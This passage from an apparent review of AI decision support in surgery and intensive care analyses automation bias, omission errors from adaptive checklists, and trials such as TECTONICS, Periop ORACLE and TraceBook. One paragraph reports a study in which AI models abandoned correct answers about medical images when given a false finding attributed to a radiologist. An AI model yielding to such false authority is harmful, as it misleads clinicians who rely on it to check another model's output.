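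The objection is a good reason to be careful about the name "automation bias", but a patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if a human adviser would have been equally persuasive. Software also spreads a mistake further. A senior doctor who misremembers when to stop empagliflozin misleads the colleagues who ask her, while one badly worded line in PEACH's protocols could affect every patient on the drug. The objection also covers only false statements, and a tool can miss a danger without giving the clinician any false information about the patient.

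Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of error, systematic bias, in which a model is wrong in a consistent direction. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians in their randomized study diagnosed written cases less accurately when the AI's recommendations were biased, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. A checklist model trained at another hospital could have such a bias, for example by underestimating older patients' risks.

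### Surgeons and the wrong incision line

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested surgeons in a study published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, reports that 19 surgeons judged incision suggestions laid over 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. The suggestions were mock-ups of AI output, some correct and some wrong.

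The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%. If accuracy means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, these figures imply about 160 correct suggestions. A surgeon who accepted every suggestion would then have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons in the study.

The 16-percentage-point gap between the two acceptance rates is more informative than the 60.6%. The gap would be 100 points for a surgeon who always told good suggestions from bad, and zero for one who chose at random. Assuming the judgments are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points. That range is too narrow, because each surgeon made many of the judgments.

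Suppose a real system made 100 suggestions, of which ten were wrong. At these rates, surgeons would accept about 69 of the 90 correct suggestions and six of the ten wrong ones. They would reject 21 correct suggestions to stop four wrong ones, and the share of wrong suggestions would fall only from 10% before the review to 8% of those accepted. The review may still be worth doing, since a cut in the wrong place can injure the bile duct, while a needless rejection only returns the surgeon to her own judgment.

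The small gap is also a reason to doubt that blind trust is the whole explanation. These surgeons rejected nearly a quarter of the correct suggestions, so they may have had trouble telling which line was right. If so, the problem is the difficulty of verification that Lyell and Coiera describe, and urging surgeons to be more skeptical would mostly make them reject more good suggestions along with the bad.

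Still images probably contribute to that difficulty. A surgeon at the console can move the camera, pull on the tissue to see what it is attached to, and remember what the last ten minutes of dissection revealed, but a surgeon looking at a single frame cannot. The surgeons also knew that no patient would be hurt, which could have made them careless, though they had none of the distractions of a real operation. The acceptance rate in practice could therefore be higher or lower than 60.6%.

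In the randomized study *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of real injuries with or without an AI overlay that highlights anatomy. For one video, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Among surgeons with a certificate of skill in keyhole surgery, 70.4% recognized the injury with the overlay and 84.6% without it. That difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the idea that overlays distract experts speculative. They did not plant wrong advice, so the study provides little evidence about whether surgeons defer to it.

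### Why the rates range from 7% to 64%

The rates differ mostly because the studies use different denominators. The surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong suggestions, while the pathology experts' 7% is a share of all their judgments with the AI, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. As a share of all judgments in the study by Morais and colleagues, the surgeons' 43 accepted errors come to about 19%.

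The 7% is in line with older research. Rosbach and colleagues note that the studies in Goddard and colleagues' review found rates of 6–11% when they counted correct decisions that people changed to match wrong advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely.

At least one figure comes from real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. For a patient awaiting surgery, taking blood thinners for a condition they don't have would add a risk of bleeding.

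| Who received the wrong advice | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students with false drug alerts | Cases in which they withheld the safe drug | 64% |
| Surgeons with incision suggestions | Wrong suggestions accepted | 61% |
| Clinicians with computer-read heart tracings | Wrong readings accepted | 25% |
| Pathology experts with tumor estimates | All judgments that went from right to wrong | 7% |

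How often patients would be exposed also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Researchers who plant errors make them common so that they can observe enough of them. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the Qazi trial and for 30% of the later mammograms in the Dratsch experiment. The lung pathology model was wrong in 2.3% of readings. If pathologists accepted 60% of its errors, they would follow bad advice in about 1.4% of readings.

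The result of that multiplication may be too optimistic, because the acceptance rate probably isn't fixed. A person who sees a wrong suggestion every third case has more reason to stay alert than one who sees it every 44th case. The laboratory rates could therefore understate how readily clinicians accept the rare errors of a good tool. They could also overstate it, since clinicians in practice know their patients and have more to lose.

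### When nothing appears on the list

All the rates above are for commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong statement. An adaptive checklist that drops the airway question causes a different problem, because it gives the team nothing to accept or reject. Testing for this requires omission experiments, which are rarer. In these, the software fails to mention a danger and researchers count how many people find it anyway.

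In Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues' prescribing experiment with students, each of nine invented patients had one clearly dangerous prescription. The students received no alerts for three patients and an alert about the dangerous drug for three others. For the remaining three, the system failed to warn about the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one.

| Alerts | Dangerous prescription missed | Safe drug withheld |
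|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions, so most of the 77.8% reflects how hard the task was. The faulty system added 29 percentage points, even though the researchers had told the students that the alerts were sometimes wrong and to always double-check, and had put a drug reference within easy reach.

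Those 29 points may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone. The false alert appeared alongside it, and students who had already dealt with one apparent error may have stopped looking for another. An adaptive checklist that dropped one item and got the rest right would not have a false alert to distract them. The participants were students with an average age of 24, and few had any training in electronic prescribing.

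The alerts would still have helped these students overall. If the system had caught 85% of the dangerous prescriptions and failed on the other 15%, the students would have missed about 19%, compared with 49% on their own. A tool that finds most of the dangers can greatly help someone who would otherwise miss half of them, even if she stops checking for the rest.

The anesthetist in the running example misses only 10% by herself, so she has less to gain from the tool and more to lose by relying on it. When the system failed to warn the students, they caught 22% of the dangerous prescriptions instead of 51%, a drop of more than half. If the anesthetist's catch rate fell by the same share, she would catch 39% of the 30 patients the tool missed, and 18 would go unnoticed, only slightly fewer than the 20 she missed without any tool. If her miss rate instead rose in proportion to the students',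 from 10% to 16%, only five would go unnoticed. No experiment with anesthetists shows which estimate is more accurate.

Research outside medicine also suggests that the aid itself causes omissions. In a NASA-funded study, *Automation*, Skitka compared people's performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. The omission errors came from having the aid rather than from a general tendency to be complacent, though the aid modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that deference is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A short checklist with no warnings could easily give that impression.

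Working in a team may not protect clinicians from automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to it as people deciding alone. A surgical team differs from a flight crew because the surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurse know different things about the patient. But if all three hear the same shortened checklist, they all miss the question that might have prompted one of them to share what the others didn't know.

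A second AI is not necessarily independent either. Roy, Rashid and Mia had four AI models answer a question about each of several medical images, then gave them a false finding. When the finding came from a software tool, the weakest model abandoned its correct answer in 83% of cases and the strongest in one case out of 13. When the same finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, the strongest model abandoned its correct answer in ten of the 13. The numbers are tiny, and the researchers changed the form of the message along with its supposed source. Still, a hospital that used one model to check another's checklist would need to have the second model reach its own view from the patient's record, and keep the first model's conclusions from influencing that view.

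The experiment closest to an adaptive checklist comes from aviation. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared paper and electronic checklists in a simulated engine shutdown. It concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its display of the system's state instead of looking at the system itself. The items that TraceBook ticks in advance at the Chinese hospital could have the same effect. A nurse who sees "blood samples taken" already ticked has little reason to look for the samples, so if the record is wrong, she is less likely to find out.

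## Have risk predictions and remote decision support improved surgical care?

A tool that sometimes misleads clinicians could still be worth having if patients do better overall. To find out, researchers have to give surgical teams the tool for some real patients and not for others, then compare deaths and complications. Such a trial measures the tool's net effect, but because researchers don't plant errors in it, it can't show how often clinicians followed a particular mistake.

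The two largest trials were run at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. One tested whether a risk model helps clinicians predict complications, and the other tested whether advice from a remote room helps patients. Both took place during operations rather than before them, and neither involved a checklist.

### A control tower for anesthesia

The hospital set up an Anesthesiology Control Tower, a room away from the operating rooms where a small team watched dozens of operations at once. The team always included a senior anesthesiologist and a research coordinator, and sometimes a resident or nurse anesthetists. Their screens showed patients' records, live vital signs, alerts from a monitoring program called AlertWatch and a machine-learning model's estimates of each patient's risks.

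*Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tower staff worked. Early in an operation, they could review the patient's record and send the anesthetist a message listing the main risks and suggested precautions. The anesthetist could reply that a risk was wrong. As the operation went on, the tower staff watched the alerts, discarded those they thought irrelevant and contacted the operating room about the rest. The anesthetist was free to ignore the advice.

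The filtering was partly a response to alert fatigue. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, which reports the tower's pilot trial, suggests that having remote clinicians screen the alerts could reduce both fatigue and oversights. However, the tower staff can also discard a true warning before it reaches the anesthetist.

Like an adaptive checklist, the early messages listed dangers and precautions for an individual patient. But they arrived after surgery had begun, when it was too late to stop a drug or treat anemia.

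### Closer to the model, but more accurate?

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports Periop ORACLE, a trial inside the control tower in which 89 anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists reviewed the records of 5,071 surgical patients. They estimated each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within seven days. A randomly chosen half of the reviews included the model's predictions.

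*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a model display that showed a probability, such as a 4.5% chance of kidney injury, and the facts that contributed most to it. The display left out confidence intervals because most of the clinicians who advised on its design said they would find them overwhelming. Clinicians gave their own predictions on a five-step scale from very low to very high risk.

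| | Without the model | With the model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model about death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model about kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Accuracy in predicting death (AUROC) | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Accuracy in predicting kidney injury (AUROC) | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

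Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a clinician and a model each label 80 of 100 patients low risk and 20 high risk, they would agree on about 68 patients by chance, 64 of them low risk and four high risk. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it counts "high" against "very high" as a smaller disagreement than "low" against "very high".

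Subtracting kappa from 1 gives disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected by chance. For kidney injury, this share fell from 0.46 to 0.21. If chance disagreement was similar in the two groups, seeing the model removed more than half of the disagreement about kidney injury and about a third of the disagreement about death.

Accuracy changed much less. Given 100 pairs of patients, each with one patient who had kidney injury and one who did not, clinicians would rank about 69 pairs correctly without the model and about 73 with it.

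One interpretation is that the clinicians deferred to the model without becoming more accurate, because moving their predictions toward the model's worsened about as many rankings as it corrected. The results for death fit this interpretation, but they also fit others. Only 98 patients died, so the confidence interval is wide and includes both a substantial improvement and a substantial loss of accuracy.

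For kidney injury, which 450 patients had, a modest benefit is more likely than none. The interval barely includes zero, and it also includes 0.07, the smallest improvement that Fritz and colleagues considered clinically meaningful when they planned the trial. Judging by the interval's width, a trial this size would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result if the true improvement were 0.046. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 11,000 patients. The trial's published conclusion that machine learning did not improve clinicians' performance is therefore too strong for kidney injury.

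*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* offers a third interpretation, that the clinicians anchored on their own predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in agreement, since kappa would barely have changed if they had kept to their own views. They more likely moved partway toward the predictions they were shown, as the pathology experts did with an AI's estimates of tumor cells.

It is unclear why moving toward this model helped clinicians so little. In tests on past patients at the same hospital, the version that the researchers retrained in February 2022 had an AUROC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury. If it had stayed that accurate, clinicians who copied it closely should have done much better than 0.79 and 0.73. Perhaps the model was less accurate for new patients, or the five-step scale lost much of the detail in its predictions. Clinicians may also have overridden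 the model when it was right, which would mean they deferred too little.

The tower clinicians also had little to add to the model's prediction, because they worked from the same records and did not examine the patient.

### Advice for half the operating rooms

A better prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The larger trial, TECTONICS, tested whether the control tower's advice led to better outcomes. Every midnight from July 2019 to January 2023, a computer randomly assigned each operating room to tower support or usual care for the coming day. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) compared 35,302 operations with support and 36,625 without it.

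| Outcome | Tower support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium, among intensive care patients | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant effect on more immediate measures of care, such as blood pressure during surgery or blood sugar at the end of it.

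The trial tested the whole service rather than the risk model alone. Tower staff could consult the model when choosing which cases to review, but they also used their own judgment, and many of their messages were about routine tasks. A more accurate model might therefore have made little difference to the result.

### How few patients the advice reached

Tower staff passed on alerts about 2,044 of the 35,302 patients in the support group, or 5.8%. The true share was slightly higher, because a database fault destroyed the logs for 67 of the 833 study days. With so few contacts, even very good advice would have had little effect on the average:

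overall relative reduction = (share of all deaths that occur among contacted patients) × (relative reduction among those patients).

If the 5.8% of patients whose clinicians were contacted had average risk, and the alerts cut their deaths by a quarter, overall deaths would fall by about 1.5%, or nine or ten out of about 640. The trial could not have detected such a benefit, because its confidence interval ran from 13% fewer deaths to 16% more. Even if these patients had three times the average risk, overall deaths would fall by only about 4%.

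This doesn't fully explain the result, because the tower staff also reviewed patients' records and sent recommendations for 9,246 patients in the support group, about 27% of those with intact logs. If these patients had average risk and the messages cut their rate of kidney injury by a quarter, the overall reduction would have been nearly 7%, just inside the trial's confidence interval. But the staff tended to choose sicker patients. If those patients had one and a half times the average risk, the same effect would have produced an overall reduction of about 10%, which is outside the interval. The messages probably did not prevent that much kidney injury.

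In their protocol for the trial, King and colleagues set an ambitious target of reducing deaths from 2% to 1.5%, a reduction of one quarter. If the 27% of patients had an average risk of death, the recommendations would have had to prevent nearly every death among them to meet that target.

Operating room staff also did not follow all the advice. In a random sample of contacts, the recommendation was actionable in 69% of cases and staff followed it in 51%. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, staff followed almost three-quarters of the advice they could act on. The anesthetist in the room may have known something the tower staff did not, so not following the other quarter isn't necessarily under-reliance.

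Some of the tower's benefit may also have reached the comparison group. The same anesthetists worked in both groups, and many took turns in the tower, so a message about one patient's blood sugar could improve the care of a later patient in either group. The tower staff also contacted usual-care rooms when they believed a patient was in immediate danger, for example if the anesthetic was not being delivered. They made contact about alerts for 238 patients in that group. Withholding such warnings would have been unethical, but because both groups received them, the comparison leaves out the benefit of the most urgent ones.

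Barnes-Jewish may also have had less room for improvement than most hospitals. Its preoperative clinic had already assessed about 90% of the patients, and its anesthesiologists specialized in particular kinds of surgery and supervised few rooms at a time. Remote advice might help more at a hospital without those safeguards, but nobody has run a comparable trial at one.

In one secondary analysis, patients whose cases the tower staff reviewed died more often than matched patients in usual care. The researchers think the staff picked out patients who were sicker in ways the matching could not capture. This is a much better explanation than that their advice was dangerous, because deaths in the two randomized groups were almost equal.

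The tower's designers had reason to expect a benefit, since remote monitoring had seemed to work in intensive care. Fritz and colleagues cite a study at one medical center where the death rate fell by nearly two percentage points as its units adopted remote support. But two later trials that randomized whole intensive care units found no effect on patients' outcomes, although one found that staff followed protocols more closely. The early and later results differ much as the eight-hospital checklist study and the Ontario study do.

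### When staff see little use for the score

Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and doctors who had used CARES-ML, Singapore General Hospital's risk score, at the hospital's preoperative clinic. The interviews took place between February and August 2025, after the tool had been in routine use for well over a year.

The staff thought the score could help with ambiguous cases but not much with routine ones. Its output seemed generic and often added nothing to their own judgment. They were also unsure what they should do about a given risk level, and some had come to treat the score as a procedural step rather than part of patient care.

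This differs from the hospital's own account, in which each risk level leads to steps such as treating anemia or planning an intensive care bed. The hospital may have had clear written advice that staff did not see as their job to follow. Interviewees said that unclear roles and a professional hierarchy left nobody feeling responsible for the tool. For instance, a nurse who sees a high score may assume the anesthesiologist will deal with it, while the anesthesiologist assumes the surgeon already has.

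Staff also distrusted the score because they couldn't see what went into it and knew of little evidence that it improved outcomes. Training was inconsistent, and the fragmented screen layout made the tool tiring to use.

These complaints point to under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. In the running example, the tool correctly flags 170 of the 200 patients at risk. If staff act on only half of those warnings, 85 of those 170 patients get no benefit from the tool.

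The interviews don't show how often under-reliance happened. Ignoring advice is under-reliance only if the advice was correct, and Thai did not compare staff's decisions with patients' outcomes. If the score repeated what an experienced nurse already knew, she lost nothing by ignoring it. The researchers also chose the 27 interviewees to get a range of experience, so the interviews show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are.

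Under-reliance and automation bias can occur with the same tool. The staff found CARES-ML most promising for ambiguous cases, where they are least able to recognize a wrong score. A clinic could therefore ignore the tool for most patients but defer to it for the few whose risk is hardest to judge.

The effort needed to act on advice may also affect whether clinicians follow it. In Periop ORACLE, clinicians readily moved their ratings toward the model's, which only required choosing a different option on a form. Acting on a high risk score may mean finding an intensive care bed or persuading a surgeon to wait. This could explain how clinicians can agree with a prediction without acting on it.

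*Healthcare professionals' perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles* reports similar doubts about estimates of which patients will have lasting pain after an operation. The professionals interviewed doubted that the estimates would fit into their work, though they also saw how the information could help them tailor care. Some were reluctant partly because they feared that a high predicted risk could lead others to refuse a patient surgery.

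### Predictions tied to a care plan

*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, a 2026 review, describes how a Danish team tried to make instructions clearer by linking each risk level to a set package of care. The team developed a model on registry data from 18,403 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer, tested it on another 806, and then used it in the care of 194. The model estimated each patient's risk of dying within a year and assigned them to one of four groups, with more intensive preparation and aftercare for those at higher risk.

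Severe complications affected 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% of those who received standard care earlier. Medical complications were also less common (23.7% compared with 37.3%), and fewer patients had to return to the hospital.

These are the most encouraging results for any preoperative risk model discussed here, but they come from a small before-and-after study, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Even if the program caused the whole improvement, the model may have added little, because exercise training, better nutrition and treatment for anemia could have helped just as much if a surgeon, rather than the model, had decided who needed them.

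A randomized trial now under way can separate the effect of the model from that of the care packages. Zealand University Hospital's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* describes a plan to enroll 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals. An experienced surgeon will judge the risk without the model for half the patients, and a surgeon will have the model's estimate for the other half. Both groups can receive any of the same four packages, so the only planned difference is how the surgeon chooses among them.

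In this trial, patients in either of the two higher-risk groups may wait two to four weeks longer for cancer surgery while staff improve their fitness, so a patient whose risk the model overestimates may be delayed unnecessarily. The researchers cite evidence that delays of up to seven weeks do not reduce long-term survival for most stages of the disease. A patient whom the model wrongly rates as low risk has surgery sooner but misses the extra preparation.

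The trial may not settle whether AI-assisted risk assessment makes surgery safer. The researchers chose its size to detect a saving of about $95 per patient, assuming that surgeons working alone put too many patients in the high-risk groups. With 600 patients in each group, the trial would probably fail to detect a difference in severe complications smaller than six or seven percentage points. The earlier study found a difference of about nine points, but its comparison patients did not get the new program. Both groups get it in this trial, so the difference is likely to be smaller.

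Singapore General Hospital has also planned a randomized trial of CARES-ML in which clinicians see the risk level for only half the patients. Goh reports that the hospital wanted the trial because there was no conclusive evidence that such models improve outcomes. The trial's hypothesis is that showing the risk level will cut deaths within a year by 30%, according to a copy of the registry entry on MedPath, a clinical trials website.

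A 30% reduction in deaths is an ambitious target. If the tool flags patients who account for 85% of the deaths and clinicians act on half of its warnings, their actions would have to prevent about 71% of the deaths among the patients they treat differently (0.85 × 0.50 × 0.71 ≈ 0.30). The real requirement is probably higher, because doctors who can't see the score will still recognize and treat many of the same patients.

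A smaller benefit would be very hard to detect. If acting on a warning prevented 20% of deaths, then by the same figures overall deaths would fall by 8.5%. A trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group, nearly three times as many as TECTONICS had, for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction when 2% of patients die. Most studies are far smaller. Mevik (2026), a review of models that predict surgical complications, found mainly small feasibility studies, especially of tools that predict low blood pressure during surgery.

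Tundra Space lists December 2027 as the planned completion date for the Singapore trial. If deaths do not fall, the interviews suggest one possible reason. Unless the researchers record what clinicians did after seeing each score, they won't be able to tell whether the predictions were poor or clinicians didn't use them.

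## Have adaptive checklists reduced errors?

Clinicians who used an adaptive checklist on intensive care ward rounds completed more items and left fewer critical ones unchecked. No published trial appears to have tested whether an AI-adapted checklist reduces errors in the operating room, and the intensive care studies did not count the errors that adaptation can cause.

### Two studies from Eindhoven

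Both intensive care studies come from the Dutch group that developed TraceBook, the rule-based system described earlier. *Intelligent dynamic clinical checklists improved checklist compliance in the intensive care unit* (2017) reports a simulation in which 20 clinicians worked through 116 scenarios drawn from six typical cases. In this crossover study, the same clinicians used both the adaptive checklist and the unit's usual methods, so differences in skill between clinicians largely canceled out. The researchers decided in advance which items each case required.

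Ashley De Bie, one of the developers, then tested TraceBook on real ward rounds in a 35-bed unit at Catharina Hospital. Observers watched 352 rounds over eight weeks while staff used a paper checklist, and 366 rounds over another eight weeks while staff used TraceBook.

| Median result | Simulation, usual methods | Simulation, adaptive list | Real rounds, paper list | Real rounds, adaptive list |
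|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 73.6% | 100% | 75.1% | 100% |
| Critical items left unchecked | 23.1% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Stay in intensive care | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2 days | 1 day |

A median of zero means that staff checked every critical item in at least half the scenarios or rounds, but they may have missed some in the others. On a quarter of the real rounds with TraceBook, staff checked 94.4% of the items or fewer. The gains are still large, and they are similar in the simulation and on the ward.

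The ward study compared one period with a later one, so other changes between them, such as new staff or a new sedation policy, could have contributed to the gain. Patients were about equally ill in both periods, so a difference in illness is an unlikely explanation. Observers were also present in both, so their presence alone should not explain the gain. The tool's novelty might, however, and eight weeks is too short to show whether staff would keep completing every item once they were used to the tool.

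The shorter stay is much less certain than the rise in completion. Its *p*-value was 0.05, the usual limit for significance, and with stays this short, the median can shift by a whole day when only a few patients leave earlier. MedPath's *TraceBook*, a copy of the study's registration, lists 24 secondary outcomes, 20 of which concern something other than users' opinions. If TraceBook had affected none of those 20, and they were independent of each other, there would still have been a 64% chance that at least one would look statistically significant. Catharina Hospital (2020) also reports less pain and less unnecessary antibiotic use with TraceBook, and the same caution applies to those results.

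Neither study isolates the effect of adaptation. Unlike a paper list, TraceBook appears on a screen, draws data from several hospital systems and chooses items for the patient. Any of these differences could have raised completion. In the smart-glasses study described earlier, the display alone seems to have produced most of the gain. To find out what adaptation adds, researchers would have to compare an adaptive list with a fixed list on the same kind of screen.

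### What a completion rate leaves out

The completion rate can also overstate the benefit of an adaptive list, because it leaves out any precautions the software wrongly drops. Suppose 20 precautions matter for a patient. With a fixed list of all 20, staff check 15, or 75%. An adaptive list wrongly drops four, and staff check the remaining 16. The adaptive list has helped staff cover one more precaution, but the completion rate is now 100%, even though they checked only 80% of the precautions that matter.

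The simulation offered some protection against this because the researchers had fixed the required items beforehand, so an item that the software wrongly dropped would have counted as unchecked. But the error would go undetected if the answer key and the software's rules omitted the same item, for example because both were based on the same incomplete guideline.

On real rounds, there was no list of correct items to check TraceBook against, and none of the registered outcomes counts items that it should have shown but didn't. Some outcomes could show the effects of these omissions, such as the number of days on which patients had a wrong prescription for blood thinners. The registration also lists the number of items that the software ticked, or could have ticked, automatically, because such ticks raise the completion rate without anyone looking at the patient.

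Researchers could count dropped items directly by having staff ask a random sample of patients the hidden questions as well. This would take a lot of work when the danger is rare. In the running example, 8,850 of the 10,000 patients get no airway warning, and 30 of those (one in 295) have a difficult airway. Staff would have to examine about 3,000 unflagged patients to find ten misses.

### When better care does not save lives

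The largest randomized test in intensive care of whether patients do better when staff complete more of a checklist was CHECKLIST-ICU (2016). It used a fixed list in Brazil. The trial, described in *A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention*, randomly assigned 118 intensive care units to a quality improvement program or to routine care. In the program units, a nurse read out a checklist of 11 care processes on the daily round, and the team set goals for the day. Each afternoon, a nurse contacted the doctor on call about anything still undone.

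Staff used the checklist on about 91% of the weekdays that patients spent in the program units, according to Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarizes trials. Lack of use therefore does not explain why the trial failed. Care also improved in several ways. Patients had a urinary catheter, which can cause infections, on 62.8% of days, compared with 74.8% under routine care. More staff gave positive answers about teamwork (53.8% compared with 45.8%).

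Deaths did not fall detectably. In the program units, 32.9% of patients died in the hospital within 60 days, compared with 34.8% in the other units, but patients in the program units were slightly less severely ill to begin with. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). Given a death rate of 34.8% under routine care, that interval covers anything from a rate about four percentage points lower to one five points higher. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the program reduced deaths, but it does not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

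The catheter result suggests that completing a step may not benefit the patient. Fewer patients had catheters, but urinary infections linked to catheters did not become less common. There were 158 in the program units and 151 in the others, or about 6.6 and 6.0 per 1,000 days of patient care, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps staff removed catheters mainly from patients who were unlikely to get an infection anyway.

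CHECKLIST-ICU used the same list for everyone, so it does not show that an adaptive list would fail. But it had a comparison group, which the ward study of TraceBook lacked, and it found no clear effect on the length of stay in intensive care either (0.24 days shorter, with a confidence interval from 0.67 days shorter to 0.19 days longer). Its patients had all been in intensive care for more than two days, whereas half of TraceBook's patients stayed for one day or less, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

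### What researchers have measured in surgery

PEACH, the Singapore chatbot that drafts preoperative plans, is the closest thing to an adaptive surgical checklist that has been tested in a randomized trial. Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and economic impact of a large language model in perioperative medicine*, had resident doctors see patients both with and without it. Overall, PEACH did not significantly reduce documentation time. It saved 5.77 minutes per patient for moderately complex patients (*p* = 0.010), and it saved experienced doctors 4.6 minutes (*p* = 0.040). These subgroup results are weaker evidence than the overall result, because testing several subgroups makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. If the saving for moderately complex patients is real, PEACH probably saved less time, or added time, for simple or very complex ones.

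Reviewers preferred the PEACH-assisted notes in 57.1% of cases. These notes were also somewhat better at including a list of the patient's issues (*p* = 0.05). This finding is closest to a checklist's purpose, because such a list can remind the team of a forgotten risk. But a reviewer may prefer a well-organized note that omits something, and the trial's main measures did not include patient harm.

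The trial included only 14 doctors and 272 consultations. On days assigned to PEACH, doctors saw 26 patients without using it, and the researchers counted these patients in the comparison group. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that this gives up some of the protection of randomization. SingHealth's press release *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe* (2025) reports that doctors used PEACH mainly for complex cases. The 26 patients may therefore have been simpler cases with shorter notes, in which case counting them in the comparison group would make PEACH look slower than it was.

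SingHealth also reports that doctors rated PEACH 4.94 out of 5 for safety. That score reflects their experience of using the tool, so it cannot account for dangers that neither they nor PEACH detected. The projected savings of about $146,000 a year also call for caution, because they are at the top of the range of about $36,000 to $146,000 that Ke and colleagues found when they varied the assumptions.

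Other surgical studies come close to the question without answering it:

- *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis, lists a randomized trial by Qi and colleagues with 600 patients. It was a non-inferiority trial of AI-assisted preoperative evaluation, a design that tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The meta-analysis rates its risk of bias as moderate.
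- Medroa, Heining and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of a novel voice-enabled prototype*, had 12 surgical staff try VoiceCheck, which leads a team through the surgical checklist by voice. They liked it, and the software recognized 92.8–94.8% of commands. At that rate, a team giving one command for each of the WHO list's 19 items would have a 64–76% chance of at least one misrecognized command, if the errors were independent. The study did not measure surgical errors.
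- Catharina Hospital reports early results from China, where doctors used TraceBook before procedures to open blocked heart arteries. The dye for these procedures can damage the kidneys. With TraceBook, almost twice as many of the patients who needed kidney protection got it. This is the most direct sign that an adaptive list can prompt a precaution before a procedure, but the hospital gives neither the starting rate nor the number of patients whose kidneys were harmed.

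James, Dixon and colleagues measured harm in *Stepped-Wedge Trial of Decision Support for Acute Kidney Injury on Surgical Units*, which introduced alerts for kidney injury on eight units in Alberta, Canada. The software identified affected patients, and staff also had a standard set of orders for treating them. The injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 16.0% of admissions with the program and 17.5% without it. The odds ratio was 0.76, but the confidence interval (0.53 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

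Staff with the program did not give fluids or stop harmful drugs significantly more often than staff without it. They used the order set for 43.5% of patients on units with electronic records and for 14.0% of a sample on units with paper charts. Because care barely changed, the small difference in outcomes was probably not due to the software. The program was also used for a complication that had already begun, whereas a preoperative checklist is meant to prevent one.

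### From old records to real patients

Researchers usually test a tool in stages, starting where mistakes cannot hurt anyone. Each stage tests something different, so a good result at one is a reason to try the next but cannot replace it.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | How well the tool's output matches recorded outcomes | Dangers nobody recorded, and how clinicians would respond |
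| Silent deployment | Whether the tool works on current, incomplete records | Whether clinicians would follow it or stop checking |
| Simulation with planted errors | How often clinicians catch a false item or notice a missing one | How often the tool makes such errors, and how people behave with real patients |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better overall | Which mistakes clinicians followed, unless researchers record them separately |

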